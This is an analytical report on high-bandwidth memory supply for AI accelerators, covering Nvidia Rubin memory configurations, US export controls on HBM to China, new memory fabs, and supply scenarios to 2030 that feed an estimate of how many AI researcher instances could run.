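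These effects are still small compared with the gains possible from software and system design, and a single software update could offset a 13% cut. Nvidia says Rubin produced 30 times as many tokens per dollar as the previous generation in outside benchmarks run at the final speeds, although it has only 2.4 times the bandwidth of a B300. Nvidia chose a favourable case, but memory bandwidth can explain only a small part of the 30-fold gain.

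The 192 GB version of Rubin Ultra holds about an eighth as many tasks as the original 1 TB design and produces a third as many tokens. Because it produces more tokens per gigabyte, three of these accelerators, with 576 GB in total, would match the output of one original, but they would hold 21 tasks instead of 58. An operator who sells fast answers might prefer the three smaller accelerators. The original design would be much better for an operator running many slow agents with long histories.

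The comparison is less favourable for large models. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up 1,000 GB, which is nearly all the memory of a 1 TB Rubin Ultra, and needs at least six of the 192 GB version. Those six would have to exchange partial results in every layer. According to ifeng, SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to put some of its HBM savings into switches and optical links, which would shorten these exchanges.

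### Why customers want lower stacks

On its October call, SK Hynix said customers were moving from 12-layer to 8-layer stacks because their HBM supply is limited and they want to build as many accelerators as possible. They therefore ask for the same number of gigabytes in more, smaller stacks (Kwon Seo-ah, 2026, *SK Hynix: Shift From 12-High to 8-High HBM Is Due to Short Supply*).

For example, 192 DRAM dies are enough for two Rubins with eight 12-high stacks each, or three with eight 8-high stacks each. On the long tasks in the table, the two Rubins with 12-high stacks produce about 1,760 tokens per second, and the three with 8-high stacks produce about 2,180, which is 24% more. The group of three holds fewer tasks, 21 instead of 26, because each accelerator needs its own copy of the weights. If the operator spread one copy across all the accelerators in a group, both groups would hold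 30 tasks and the group of three would be up to 50% faster, before counting the delay from exchanging data between accelerators.

Making three accelerators instead of two raises the number of base dies needed from 16 to 24, and also requires another processor and 50% more packaging. SK Hynix said its production plans already allowed for the additional base dies and assembly work, but it can't vouch for the supply of processors or for TSMC's packaging lines.

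If Nvidia could not get more processors, lower stacks would not give it more accelerators. Two Rubins with 8-high stacks would replace two with 12-high stacks, and their output on long tasks would fall by about 17%. A company short of processors should therefore want as much memory as possible on each one. Customers are asking for less, which suggests that they expect memory to be harder to get than processors in 2027. For Rubin in 2026, 3-nanometre wafers had looked like the tighter limit.

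High memory prices could produce the same behaviour without a physical shortage. Going from 12-high to 8-high HBM4 removes 96 GB from an accelerator with eight stacks. If HBM cost about $45 per gigabyte, this would save about $4,300 on a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Makers would need to charge roughly $45 to earn as much per wafer as they did from ordinary DRAM in the third quarter of 2026. Giving up 17% of the output for that saving would make little sense for customers with long tasks, though it would be reasonable for customers who need little capacity. Price probably contributed, but it doesn't seem enough to explain the whole change.

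SK Hynix called the change a typical example of demand overwhelming supply and said its long-term forecast had not changed. It has an interest in saying so, because investors might otherwise read smaller memories as a sign of weaker demand. HBM sales in 2027 will be one way to check its explanation. If customers are spreading scarce memory over more accelerators, HBM makers should still sell everything they produce and total sales in gigabytes should not fall, but if customers simply want less, some of the supply will be left over.

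SK Hynix also pointed out that newer dies hold more data, which makes up for much of the lost capacity. An 8-high stack of 4 GB dies holds 32 GB, only 11% less than today's 12-high HBM4. However, denser dies may also be larger. If the 4 GB die were 20% larger than the 3 GB die, eight of them would use 20% less silicon than twelve of the older dies, rather than the third less they would use if the dies were the same size. Shorter stacks also fail less often in bonding.

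Nvidia recently agreed with SK Group, the parent of SK Hynix, on a $500 billion partnership under which the companies will develop HBM4 and HBM4E in several configurations, according to Kwon Seo-ah. Nvidia can then choose between configurations late, depending on how much memory it gets and what customers will pay for.

### The US controls on HBM for China

The other case began in December 2024, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, restricted sales to China of HBM and the equipment for making it. The aim was to keep China from buying or producing anything more advanced than it could already make. HBM was a convenient target because memory makers ship it separately from the processor. In *High-Bandwidth Memory*, Grunewald and Akula (2026) describe the rules and their weaknesses in detail and argue for tighter controls. Both worked on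 the subject at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group.

The US government signalled for nine months that controls were coming, and in that time Huawei and Baidu bought about 6 million stacks from Samsung. The rules took effect a month after they were announced. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million more stacks, worth around $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024. That was about 8% of the year's worldwide HBM sales.

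The price of about $200 per stack suggests an older generation of HBM. At the $12 per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumes elsewhere, a stack would hold about 17 GB, less than half as much as a Rubin stack.

The controls covered separate HBM stacks but not HBM already joined to a processor. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung's HBM loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it. SemiAnalysis thinks this trade has stopped, because the companies' revenues have returned to normal. The trade is fairly good evidence that Chinese chipmakers expected to run short, since they would have had little reason to pay for a useless processor and its removal if they had enough memory or could buy it more easily.

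China can get much more HBM by buying finished accelerators. The Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which has 141 GB of HBM, to China. Grunewald and Akula describe this as a softer line on the country. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which would contain nearly 100 million GB of HBM. That is almost as much as Chinese factories might make in 2026, since the 7 million stacks estimated below would hold about 112 million GB at 16 GB each. The decision therefore makes the HBM controls less effective at limiting how much AI China can run, even if it doesn't help Chinese chipmakers.

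The rules on equipment have gaps too. They apply to foreign machines that contain any chip made with US technology, as almost all do, but they exempt companies based in Japan, the Netherlands and some other allied countries. Informal agreements with these countries cover the most advanced lithography machines that CXMT could use. Dutch and Japanese firms can still sell older ones, which a chipmaker can use to produce finer patterns by exposing each layer several times, although this is slower and causes more defects. The controls also don't cover hybrid bonding equipment, which future generations of HBM will probably need.

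The US left CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, off its Entity List when it added 140 other companies. American firms need a licence to supply companies on that list, and licences are hard to get. The US put CXMT on a different list, which only prevents the US defence department from doing business with it. Grunewald and Akula attribute CXMT's lighter treatment to lobbying by Japan on behalf of Tokyo Electron, an equipment maker that gets 45% of its revenue from China. In November 2025 the US also suspended for a year a rule that would have extended the Entity List to listed companies' majority-owned subsidiaries.

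### HBM and Ascend production in China

CXMT was making second-generation HBM in early 2026, comparable to what Korean companies first produced in 2016. It reportedly plans to skip a generation, which would put it three to four years behind the leaders. It has bought enough equipment to keep making HBM through 2026 or 2027, according to an analysis that Grunewald and Akula cite. After that it would struggle to expand production or move to newer generations.

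CXMT had reached 9% of the world DRAM market by late 2026, so it has experience with ordinary memory. Its difficulties must lie mainly in the steps particular to HBM, such as making the vertical connections and bonding thin dies. High prices for ordinary DRAM may also hold back its HBM. In 2026 Samsung could earn several times as much per wafer from ordinary memory as from HBM, and CXMT has a similar incentive to favor ordinary memory unless the Chinese government or Huawei pays it to make HBM.

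Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, announced its own HBM in September 2025. CXMT may produce most of it, or Huawei may do so with partners. In early 2026 Huawei still relied mostly on stacks it had stockpiled from Samsung, with a smaller number from SK Hynix.

Grunewald and Akula estimate that Chinese factories could make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, mostly HBM3, enough for about 600,000 accelerators. They call their estimates highly uncertain. They assume that each accelerator uses eight stacks, as Huawei's Ascend 910C does, and that 70% of packaged chips work. The result follows only if the 7 million are stacks, since 7 million divided by eight, times 0.7, is about 610,000. If they meant single dies, with eight to a stack, the memory would be enough for fewer than 80,000 accelerators. They almost certainly meant stacks, but the unit is worth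 checking before reusing the 7 million figure.

They are less strict about the stockpile, calculating that 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, which assumes that no packages fail. At the 70% yield in their 2026 forecast, the stacks would be enough for 1.1 million.

The Ascend 910C has about as much memory bandwidth as Nvidia's H100, so the whole stockpile could support the equivalent of 1.1 to 1.6 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips shipped worldwide since 2022 have as much memory bandwidth as about 21 million H100s. The stockpile was large for Huawei but amounted to only 5% to 8% of that total.

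### Did HBM hold Huawei back?

Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it makes, so the memory supply gives only an upper limit on its production in 2025 and 2026. It may have made far fewer if it ran short of processor dies, lost many chips in packaging or found too few buyers.

HBM was probably not the tightest limit on Huawei's accelerator production in 2025. Huawei was still drawing on its HBM stockpile in early 2026, more than a year after the controls took effect, so it could have built more accelerators if it had had more working processors. But Huawei knew the stacks would be hard to replace and may have used them slowly, in which case the expected shortage reduced its output before the stockpile ran out.

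If Huawei completed 600,000 accelerators a year with a yield of 70%, it would use about 6.9 million stacks a year. At that rate, its stockpile of 13 million would last just under two years, from January 2025 to around the end of 2026. Lower production or better yield would make the stockpile last longer. Once it ran out, Huawei's output would depend on domestic HBM and whatever it could still get from abroad.

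Packaging yield affects how much the memory shortage matters. At 70% yield, three of every ten sets of eight HBM stacks are wasted. Raising yield to 90% would give Huawei 29% more accelerators without any additional HBM. Some of what looks like a memory shortage may therefore be a packaging or processor problem.

The effect of software is harder to isolate. Developers have written much of their code for Nvidia's tools, so some Chinese companies might avoid Ascend chips even if Huawei had plenty. The US decision on the H200 relied partly on this kind of preference, as officials hoped that Chinese companies with access to American chips would not want Huawei's and that this would slow Huawei's progress. But the H200 also has considerably more memory bandwidth than current Chinese chips, so buyers who choose it could be avoiding Huawei's software, its older HBM or both.

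Huawei's inventory would help distinguish between these explanations. Unsold accelerators would point to software or weak demand, and unused HBM while packaging lines were busy would point to a lack of processors. If Huawei had finished processors but not enough memory to go with them, HBM would be the limit. Its decision to develop its own HBM suggests that it expected such a memory shortage.

Some of the memory that China lost may have eased the shortage elsewhere, at least where Nvidia and others could use the same generation. The effect on the number of AI systems would then be smaller worldwide than in China.

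### Substitutes for HBM

No substitute combines HBM's capacity and bandwidth with its tolerance for frequent rewriting. High-bandwidth flash stacks the kind of memory used in solid-state drives, and Ma and Patterson describe it as offering about ten times HBM's capacity at similar bandwidth. Flash takes longer to start each read and wears out when rewritten often, so it suits fixed weights much better than a KV cache that grows with every token, and it was not yet shipping in volume when they wrote in early 2026. Low-power DRAM, developed for phones, already ships in volume in Nvidia's servers, where it sits beside the CPU. It costs less per gigabyte than HBM but has much less bandwidth, and it is also scarce. According to ifeng, TrendForce says Nvidia halved the amount in each Vera Rubin module because it expects the shortage to last into 2027. SRAM, the memory on the processor itself, is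 faster than HBM but holds much less. Nvidia's Groq 3 chip reads its SRAM at 150 TB/s, almost eight times Rubin's bandwidth, but holds only 500 MB, according to Wccftech. The 70 GB of weights in the example would need 140 such chips, and each task of 100,000 tokens would need another 33. NVIDIA (2026) included racks of Groq 3 chips in the Vera Rubin platform in March and said that the platform's seven new chips were in full production, which suggests that SRAM accelerators are beyond the prototype stage but doesn't show how many chips customers have received.

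## How fast HBM output can grow

Because HBM has no ready substitute, growth in memory for AI depends on how much more HBM the three makers can produce. Their HBM output has roughly tripled since 2024, largely because they moved wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. They can't keep doing that indefinitely, so growth for the rest of the decade can't be reliably predicted from past growth.

A simple formula separates the sources of growth:

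HBM output = DRAM wafers × HBM's share of wafers × gigabytes per wafer × stacking yield

Multiplying the result by bandwidth per gigabyte gives the memory bandwidth that the new HBM adds.

### The factors and their recent rates

The world makes about 2.25 million DRAM wafers a month, based on an estimate that 900,000 wafers a month is roughly 40% of world output. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives that estimate. In October 2026 a TrendForce analyst told a Goldman Sachs webinar that Samsung and SK Hynix could each add 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month in 2027, according to Wallstreetcn. Their combined additions would equal 7–9% of world output. Micron and Chinese makers will add some too, so total growth of about 10% is a reasonable estimate. TrendForce (2025) gives a range of 10–15% for yearly growth in DRAM capacity, though this may count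 bits instead of wafers.

HBM's share of those wafers is growing much faster. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) puts it at 18% at the end of 2025, 22% at the end of 2026 and 30% at the end of 2027. *Samsung: HBM to Take Nearly 30% of DRAM Capacity Next Year* (Bu, 2026) reports that a Samsung executive gave nearly the same figures in September. If total wafers grow 10% a year, HBM wafers grow 34% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, but only 10% a year once the share stops rising.

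Figures for the individual makers are consistent with this. Bu cites an industry estimate that Samsung will raise its HBM production from 180,000 wafers a month to 250,000 in 2027, an increase of 39%. Dong (2026) reports in *Micron Says for the First Time That 2027–2028 Supply Will Be Tighter* that Micron planned to reach about 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. TrendForce summarises a Korean report that SK Hynix used about 30% of its DRAM capacity for HBM in 2025 and may use nearly 40% by 2027.

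Fitting more memory on each wafer adds little to HBM output. Samsung's newest DRAM process, 1c, yields about 70% more bits per wafer than 1a, the process two generations earlier, according to SemiAnalysis. But HBM's extra circuits and larger dies use up much of that gain. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) forecasts that HBM bit shipments will grow 50–60% in 2027. If the number of HBM wafers grows 50%, each wafer supplies at most 7% more memory.

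TrendForce's shares also help show whether the trade ratio includes yield losses. In 2026, HBM takes 22% of wafers but supplies only 9% of bits, so a wafer of other DRAM supplies about 2.9 times as many bits as an HBM wafer. That is close to Micron's ratio of 3. Since TrendForce's supply figure presumably leaves out failed chips, Micron's ratio probably already includes yield losses.

No maker publishes yearly yields, so there is no reliable growth rate for stacking yield. If SK Hynix raised its HBM4 yield from 65% to 80% over two years, its output would grow by about 11% a year from yield alone. But each new generation brings new problems. According to Kwon and Park, SK Hynix said in October that its HBM3E yield had passed the level planned for a mature product, just as customers were moving to HBM4. Over several generations, better yield probably adds only a few per cent a year to output.

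Bandwidth per gigabyte has more room to rise. A B300 can read 28 GB/s for each gigabyte of its memory, and a Rubin can read 67. TrendForce expects HBM4E to run at 14–16 gigabits per second per wire, compared with 9.375 in Rubin. At 14 gigabits per second, an 8-high HBM4E stack of 32 GB would deliver about 3.6 TB/s, or 112 GB/s per gigabyte. If HBM4E is late, Nvidia may have to use improved HBM4 at 11–12 gigabits per second instead.

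Average bandwidth per gigabyte changes more slowly because makers will keep selling older HBM. Sean (2026) reports in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* that TrendForce expects HBM4 to make up 51% of shipments in 2027. If HBM4 is a quarter of shipments in 2026 and HBM3E is the rest in both years, the average rises from 38 GB/s per gigabyte to 48, or by about a quarter.

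### Yearly output and the installed stock

Dividing HBM revenue by the average price gives a rough estimate of yearly output. At $12 per gigabyte, Micron's figures for total market revenue in 2024 and 2025 correspond to 1.5 and 2.9 exabytes (EB, or billions of gigabytes). In October the TrendForce analyst forecast that HBM revenue would grow more than 230% in 2027, to over $200 billion, and that the average price would rise 122%, to $3.70 per gigabit. Those figures imply output of about 4.5 EB in 2026 and 6.8 EB in 2027. The forecast by Chiam and colleagues implies about 4.3 EB in 2026.

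On these figures, output grew 93% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, and will grow 50% in 2027. The table breaks down the growth of the last two years. Its ranges reflect the difference between the revenue-based estimate and TrendForce's figures for bits.

| Factor | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total DRAM wafers | about 10% | about 10% |
| HBM's share of wafers | 22% | 36% |
| Gigabytes per wafer, after yield losses | 5–15% | 0–7% |
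| HBM output in gigabytes | 40–55% | 50–60% |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | about 25% | about 25% |

The number of AI systems that can run depends on how much HBM is installed in working accelerators. Sales in 2024 and 2025 add up to 4.4 EB, but Epoch AI's estimate of 70 million TB/s for all AI chips shipped since 2022 corresponds to about 2 EB. The sales figure is higher partly because some of the HBM sold was still on its way into accelerators, lost in failed packages or stockpiled in China. It may also be too high, since a real price above $12 per gigabyte would mean that less HBM was sold. An installed stock of 3 EB at the end of 2025 is a fair compromise between the two figures, and the output of 2026 would raise it to 7.5 EB.

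The stock of HBM can grow quickly even when annual output doesn't. If makers sold 4.5 EB again in 2027, the stock would still rise by 60%, to 12 EB. At the same output, it would rise by 38% in 2028 and by a smaller percentage each year after that. If factories stopped expanding, growth in running AI systems would therefore slow only gradually.

### How far HBM's share of wafers can rise

HBM will probably use all the wafers the industry adds in 2027. If total production rises from 100 wafers to 110 and HBM's share rises from 22% to 30%, HBM goes from 22 wafers to 33, while ordinary DRAM falls from 78 to 77. The TrendForce analyst similarly expects Samsung to use most of its new capacity for HBM and to increase ordinary DRAM output mainly through better processes.

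HBM's share is measured in wafers, so it already includes the extra wafer area HBM needs. The trade ratio determines how much HBM those wafers produce. Bu suggests that the loss to ordinary DRAM could be two or three times the change in HBM's share because HBM needs more wafer area, but this applies the ratio a second time.

Adding another eight percentage points a year would bring HBM to 54% of wafers in 2030. Growth would still slow, because the same eight points would increase HBM's share by 27% from a base of 30%, but by only 17% from a base of 46%. Ordinary DRAM would have about 14% fewer wafers in 2030 than in 2026. Better manufacturing processes could make up for that, but AI servers also need more ordinary DRAM, so AI companies' demand for HBM would compete with their demand for ordinary DRAM.

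Memory makers also have a financial incentive to move wafers away from HBM. TrendForce estimates that a wafer of DDR5 for 64 GB server modules has earned more than a wafer of HBM since the first quarter of 2026. It expects makers to decide how many wafers to use for HBM based on the prices they can negotiate for it.

The higher HBM prices for 2027 narrow this gap but don't close it. HBM costs $1.67 per gigabit on average in 2026, and ordinary DRAM cost $1.90 in the third quarter. An ordinary DRAM wafer yields 2.9 times as many bits as an HBM wafer, so it brought in about 3.3 times as much revenue. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) lists quarterly forecasts whose midpoints would take ordinary DRAM to about $2.40 by mid-2027. With HBM at $3.70, the ordinary wafer would still bring in 1.9 times as much. HBM would have to cost about $7 per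 gigabit to match it, but TrendForce's range for HBM4 ends at $5.50. Long-term agreements with price limits may keep ordinary DRAM below these forecasts, which would narrow the gap.

Makers nevertheless plan to give HBM more wafers, because they have already settled most of their HBM volumes for 2027 and HBM buyers also buy large amounts of server memory. Micron also has a strategic reason, since it deliberately keeps its share of the HBM market in line with its share of all DRAM, according to Wallstreetcn's account of its June call. The risk of a shift back to DDR5 is greater in 2028 because makers have fewer HBM commitments for that year.

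The share of wafers that makers allocate to HBM affects HBM output more than any single factory does. If makers kept that share at 22% in 2027, HBM output would grow by roughly 10% that year instead of 50%.

### New factories

Most of the new plants will come too late to change supply in 2027. The table lists the most recent dates for the main sites. SK Hynix's dates come from its October 2026 call, as Dong reports, and most of Micron's come from Li (2026), in *Micron: Nearly Half of 2027 Capital Spending Goes to Buildings*. The Pyeongtaek dates are October 2025 plans from a TrendForce news summary, and the Onyang date comes from Sean (2026), in *Samsung Onyang*.

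| Site | What it adds | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek P4, second phase | 60,000 wafers a month | by the second quarter of 2026 |
| SK Hynix, M15X in Cheongju | HBM4 production | full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek P3 | expansion to 115,000 wafers a month | end of 2026 |
| SK Hynix, Yongin, first plant | new DRAM plant | opens in 2027 |
| Micron, Tongluo in Taiwan | over 10% of Micron's late-2026 capacity | mid-2027 |
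| Micron, Idaho, first plant | new DRAM plant | mid-2027 |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek P5 | new plant | late 2027 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | HBM packaging | no relief before late 2027 |
| Micron, Hiroshima | new capacity in Japan | mid-2028 |
| Micron, Idaho, second plant | new DRAM plant | mid-2028 |
| Samsung, Onyang | HBM packaging | first new line in June 2028 |
| Micron, New York | new DRAM plant | no firm date |

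Some of these dates are uncertain. I-Connect007's *Micron's Acquisition of PSMC's Tongluo Fab Could Lift Global DRAM Supply Outlook* puts Tongluo's contribution in the second half of 2027, and the hardware blog post *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends*, from Borecraft, puts P5 in 2028. For Indiana, CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* says only that SK Hynix's new US and Korean plants are unlikely to ease shortages until at least late 2027. In September 2025, Micron was still preparing to start groundwork in New York.

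A new plant starts adding to supply some time after it opens. The maker puts up the building and fits out a cleanroom, where the air is filtered to keep dust off the chips. It then installs and adjusts the machines, makes trial wafers and sends samples to customers for approval. Only then can it raise production, and yields are usually low at the start.

Sumit Sadana, an adviser to Micron's chief executive, said in September that memory takes about 2,000 steps and about five months to go from the start of production to delivery, according to Wallstreetcn. If Micron's first Idaho plant starts its first wafers in mid-2027, finished memory can reach customers around the end of that year. Customer approval could delay HBM further, as it did with Samsung's HBM3E. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) likewise forecasts substantial output from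 new plants only in 2028.

SK Hynix's M15X plant is already adding output. SK Hynix expects to ship about 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the third, partly because of M15X and the company's newer manufacturing process. Supply can therefore jump when a plant matures, even though industry-wide yearly growth is much steadier.

More money won't shorten these stages much. Micron spent a little over $13 billion on plants and equipment in the 2025 financial year and about twice that in 2026. It plans to spend $25 billion in the first half of 2027 and more in the second half, according to Bao. But buildings will take almost half of the 2027 budget, compared with a third in 2026. If the year's total is $55 billion, as analysts expect, spending on buildings will roughly triple, while spending on equipment, the only part that can produce memory soon, will grow by about 60%.

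The Korean makers are also spending more. SK Hynix raised its 2026 budget to nearly 50 trillion won (about $36 billion), from roughly 30 trillion in 2025, and expects another large increase in 2027. Samsung plans to invest 76.8 trillion won in its chip division in 2026, according to Kwon, but that figure includes its foundry business. The TrendForce analyst says the main obstacles are a shortage of cleanroom space and slow machine deliveries, and expects deliveries to improve from the second half of 2027.

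### What the forecasts measure

SK Hynix expects memory supply to fall short of demand until 2030. It also expects DRAM volume to grow by about 25% in 2027. These forecasts are compatible because the 25% is growth in the demand that suppliers can meet. It is a poor guide to how much memory customers would buy if supply were not limited.

Other supply forecasts are close to this one. Micron expects worldwide memory supply, measured in bits, to grow by a little over 20% in both 2027 and 2028. TrendForce's *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* (2026) forecasts 24% growth for DRAM in 2027. All of these forecasts include ordinary memory, so they don't contradict the 50–60% growth that TrendForce expects for HBM.

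Estimates of unmet demand vary much more:

| Source | What it compares | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | DRAM supply with demand in 2026 | 1–2% short, and shorter in 2027 |
| Micron | data-centre customers' requests with what it can promise | about 150% of supply |
| SK Hynix | customers' HBM requests with what it can supply | more than 200% of supply |
| Analysts in a Nikkei report | HBM supply with demand at the end of 2027 | supply meets about 60% |

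The small gap TrendForce reports probably describes the market after high prices have driven many buyers away. Phone and PC makers that give up on buying memory no longer count as unmet demand. Memory makers count what customers ask for, including any duplicate orders. Neither measure shows how much more HBM an AI company could have bought at the current price.

The Nikkei figure comes from Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*. The same article says makers would close the gap by increasing output 12% a year for two years, while Counterpoint expects only 7.5%. These numbers can't all describe the same gap. Two years at 12% would leave output only 9% higher than two years at 7.5%, but meeting all of demand instead of 60% would take 67% more output. The growth rates probably refer to all DRAM, and the 60% to HBM.

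Analysts also disagree about when the shortage will end. Samsung, citing various market researchers, expects supply to remain tight in 2028. In the Counterpoint report *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, Hwang (2026) expects 2028 to be the turning point because several new plants will be increasing production. IDC (2026) expects the imbalance to last beyond 2027 in important parts of the market, but not indefinitely. The most optimistic forecast for buyers is from the Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell, which expects the gap to narrow considerably in 2027 and thinks the market may shrink in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*).

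### The case for a glut

Memory makers have often built too much. In the first quarter of 2023 the industry had 31 weeks of unsold stock, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*. Gluts become so severe, according to SemiAnalysis, because most of a plant's cost is already spent when it opens, so a maker keeps running wafers as long as prices cover its cash costs. All the makers do this at once, and prices keep falling. In bad downturns some eventually cut back, and plants that run at 95% of capacity in a boom can drop to 50%.

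Castellano (2026) warns in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks* that the risk of a glut will come when the new factories start up, though buyers are still short of supply today. Many of the plants in the table should be increasing production in 2028 and 2029, which fits both this warning and Sigmaintell's date for a downturn.

Investors have also become nervous. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that by late October 2026 SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak. Ganglani attributes the fall to fears that AI spending will slow because of delays in building data centres and doubts about returns. But share prices are weak evidence about factory output, and SK Hynix's rose almost 11% on the day it reported its results.

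The cost of memory to cloud companies is a better reason for concern. TrendForce expects their capital spending to grow 50% in 2027 and the share spent on memory and flash storage to rise from 47% to 68% (*Memory Prices Soar*, 2026). For every $100 they spend in 2026, $47 goes to memory and flash and $53 to everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 going to memory and flash and $48 to everything else. They would be spending less on processors, buildings and power while trying to install many more accelerators.

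Raising prices seems unlikely to work for long. Cloud companies would have to increase their budgets further, use less memory in each system or refuse the higher prices. According to Wallstreetcn, TrendForce already expects some of them to reduce memory per system and notes that some had negative free cash flow in 2026. A fall in their spending could end the shortage before the new plants open.

However, makers have learned to leave some expansion decisions until later. SK Hynix is building the shells of its Yongin and M17 plants early but will open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines according to demand. Micron plans to do the same. This lowers the risk of a glut, but a temporary slump in 2027 could reduce HBM supply in 2029.

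A glut of ordinary DRAM would help buyers of HBM at first. Falling DDR5 prices would make HBM the more profitable use of a wafer, and memory makers would convert lines to HBM as fast as they could get equipment for vias and stacking. HBM would be in surplus only if AI companies cut their orders, and memory would then no longer limit the number of AI systems.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

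Past forecasts of HBM volume were more accurate than forecasts of price and investment. TrendForce once expected HBM to supply 10% of DRAM bits in 2025, according to TelecomLead's *HBM to double DRAM share by 2025 amid oversupply concerns*. TrendForce later estimated 8%, a fifth lower, and the feared oversupply didn't happen.

In December 2025 Micron expected the HBM market to grow about 40% a year and reach $100 billion in 2028, according to MarketBeat (2025). TrendForce now expects twice that amount in 2027. Higher prices explain most of the difference, since the 6.8 EB implied for 2027 would cost about $90 billion at 2026 prices.

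Investment also exceeded expectations. According to I-Connect007's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026*, TrendForce had forecast that SK Hynix would spend $20.5 billion on DRAM in 2026 and Micron $13.5 billion. Both companies' total budgets were far higher, although those totals include flash memory. In March 2026, Micron's guidance implied spending of at least $35 billion in financial year 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Micron's Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026), but by September its plans exceeded $50 billion.

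The extra money has brought some opening dates forward. Micron moved its first Idaho plant from the second half of 2027 to mid-2027, and its second from after 2028 to mid-2028. *Samsung to break ground on Onyang HBM expansion in October* (Wang, 2026) gave 2029 as the production target for Samsung's Onyang site, while the newer date for the first line is June 2028. The two dates may refer to different stages. Work at the site began in November instead of October.

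Short-term shipments have been less reliable. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix shipped 7.4% less HBM than analysts expected, but higher prices kept its HBM revenue close to their forecasts (Ansari and Kyal, 2026, *SK Hynix postQ*). Product plans can also change within months. TrendForce's June forecast assumed 384 GB of HBM in each Rubin Ultra, but by August Nvidia was considering smaller versions. A volume estimate for the next year could easily be off by 10–20%, and the error for 2030 will be much larger.

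### Scenarios to 2030

The scenarios start from the estimates above. Makers sell 4.5 EB of HBM in 2026, and the installed stock at the end of the year is 7.5 EB, with a total bandwidth of about 270 million TB/s. New HBM averages 48 GB/s of bandwidth per gigabyte in 2027, rising in equal steps to its 2030 value.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in HBM output in 2027 | 35% | 50% | 60% |
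| Yearly growth in DRAM wafers, 2028–2030 | 7% | 12% | 15% |
| HBM's share of wafers in 2027 | 27% | 30% | 30% |
| HBM's share of wafers in 2030 | 27% | 36% | 45% |
| Yearly growth in gigabytes per wafer, including yield, 2028–2030 | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte of new HBM in 2030 | 67 GB/s | 90 GB/s | 120 GB/s |

In the low scenario, HBM4E arrives late, makers keep more wafers for DDR5, and new HBM in 2030 is no faster than Rubin's. The middle scenario uses TrendForce's figures for 2027 and assumes that the new plants open roughly on time, with a mix of 8-high and 12-high HBM4E by 2030. The high scenario requires fully equipped plants, good yields and mostly fast 8-high stacks.

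| Result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in HBM output, 2028–2030 | 7% | 25% | 45% |
| HBM output in 2030 | 7.4 EB | 13 EB | 22 EB |
| Installed HBM at the end of 2030 | 34 EB | 46 EB | 62 EB |
| Installed bandwidth at the end of 2030 | 1,800 million TB/s | 3,100 million TB/s | 5,500 million TB/s |

Output in 2030 differs threefold between the low and high scenarios, but installed capacity differs by less than a factor of two. Much of the memory installed by 2030 will be made from 2026 to 2028, when supply depends mostly on plants that already exist or are under construction. Bandwidth is less certain than capacity because it also depends on which generations makers can produce and how many layers customers choose.

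From the end of 2026, installed bandwidth grows by a factor of about 2.1 a year in the high scenario, 1.8 in the middle one and 1.6 in the low one, all below Epoch AI's average of 4.1 since 2022. If growth continued at 4.1 a year to 2030, installed bandwidth would be about 14 times as large as in the high scenario.

The middle scenario seems most likely. Its 25% yearly growth after 2027 is slightly above Micron's forecast for all memory in 2028, and Micron expects HBM demand to grow faster than ordinary DRAM demand until then. The high scenario is harder to reach because HBM would need almost half of all wafers, although ordinary DRAM would still have about 19% more wafers in 2030 than in 2027. Makers would also have to order much of the equipment by 2028 or 2029, before they know how strong demand will be in 2030.

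A slump in AI spending could also produce the low scenario, because customers would want less HBM. Some accelerators might then stand idle. Output of 7.4 EB could therefore occur with a severe shortage or with none.

All three scenarios somewhat overstate the memory in use because they assume that every stack reaches a working accelerator in the year it is sold and that operators retire nothing. If operators retired everything installed before 2026, the stock in 2030 would be 3 EB smaller.

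Stacking DRAM directly on top of processors could raise bandwidth beyond these figures. Micron's technology chief, Scott DeBoer, expects this design to reach the market in 2028 or 2029 and to become common in 2030 or 2031, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But DRAM is sensitive to heat, and engineers would have to keep it cool on top of one of the hottest chips in the data centre.

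## How many AI researchers the available memory can run

An AI researcher instance is one running copy of a model doing research, with its own task and KV cache. The capacity and bandwidth of the world's stock of HBM both limit how many instances can run.

### Two ceilings

Each limit gives a ceiling, and the lower one applies:

instances by bandwidth = (installed bandwidth × share for research × utilisation) / (tokens per second × data read per token)

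instances by capacity = (installed capacity × share for research × usable part) / (KV cache + instance's share of the weights)

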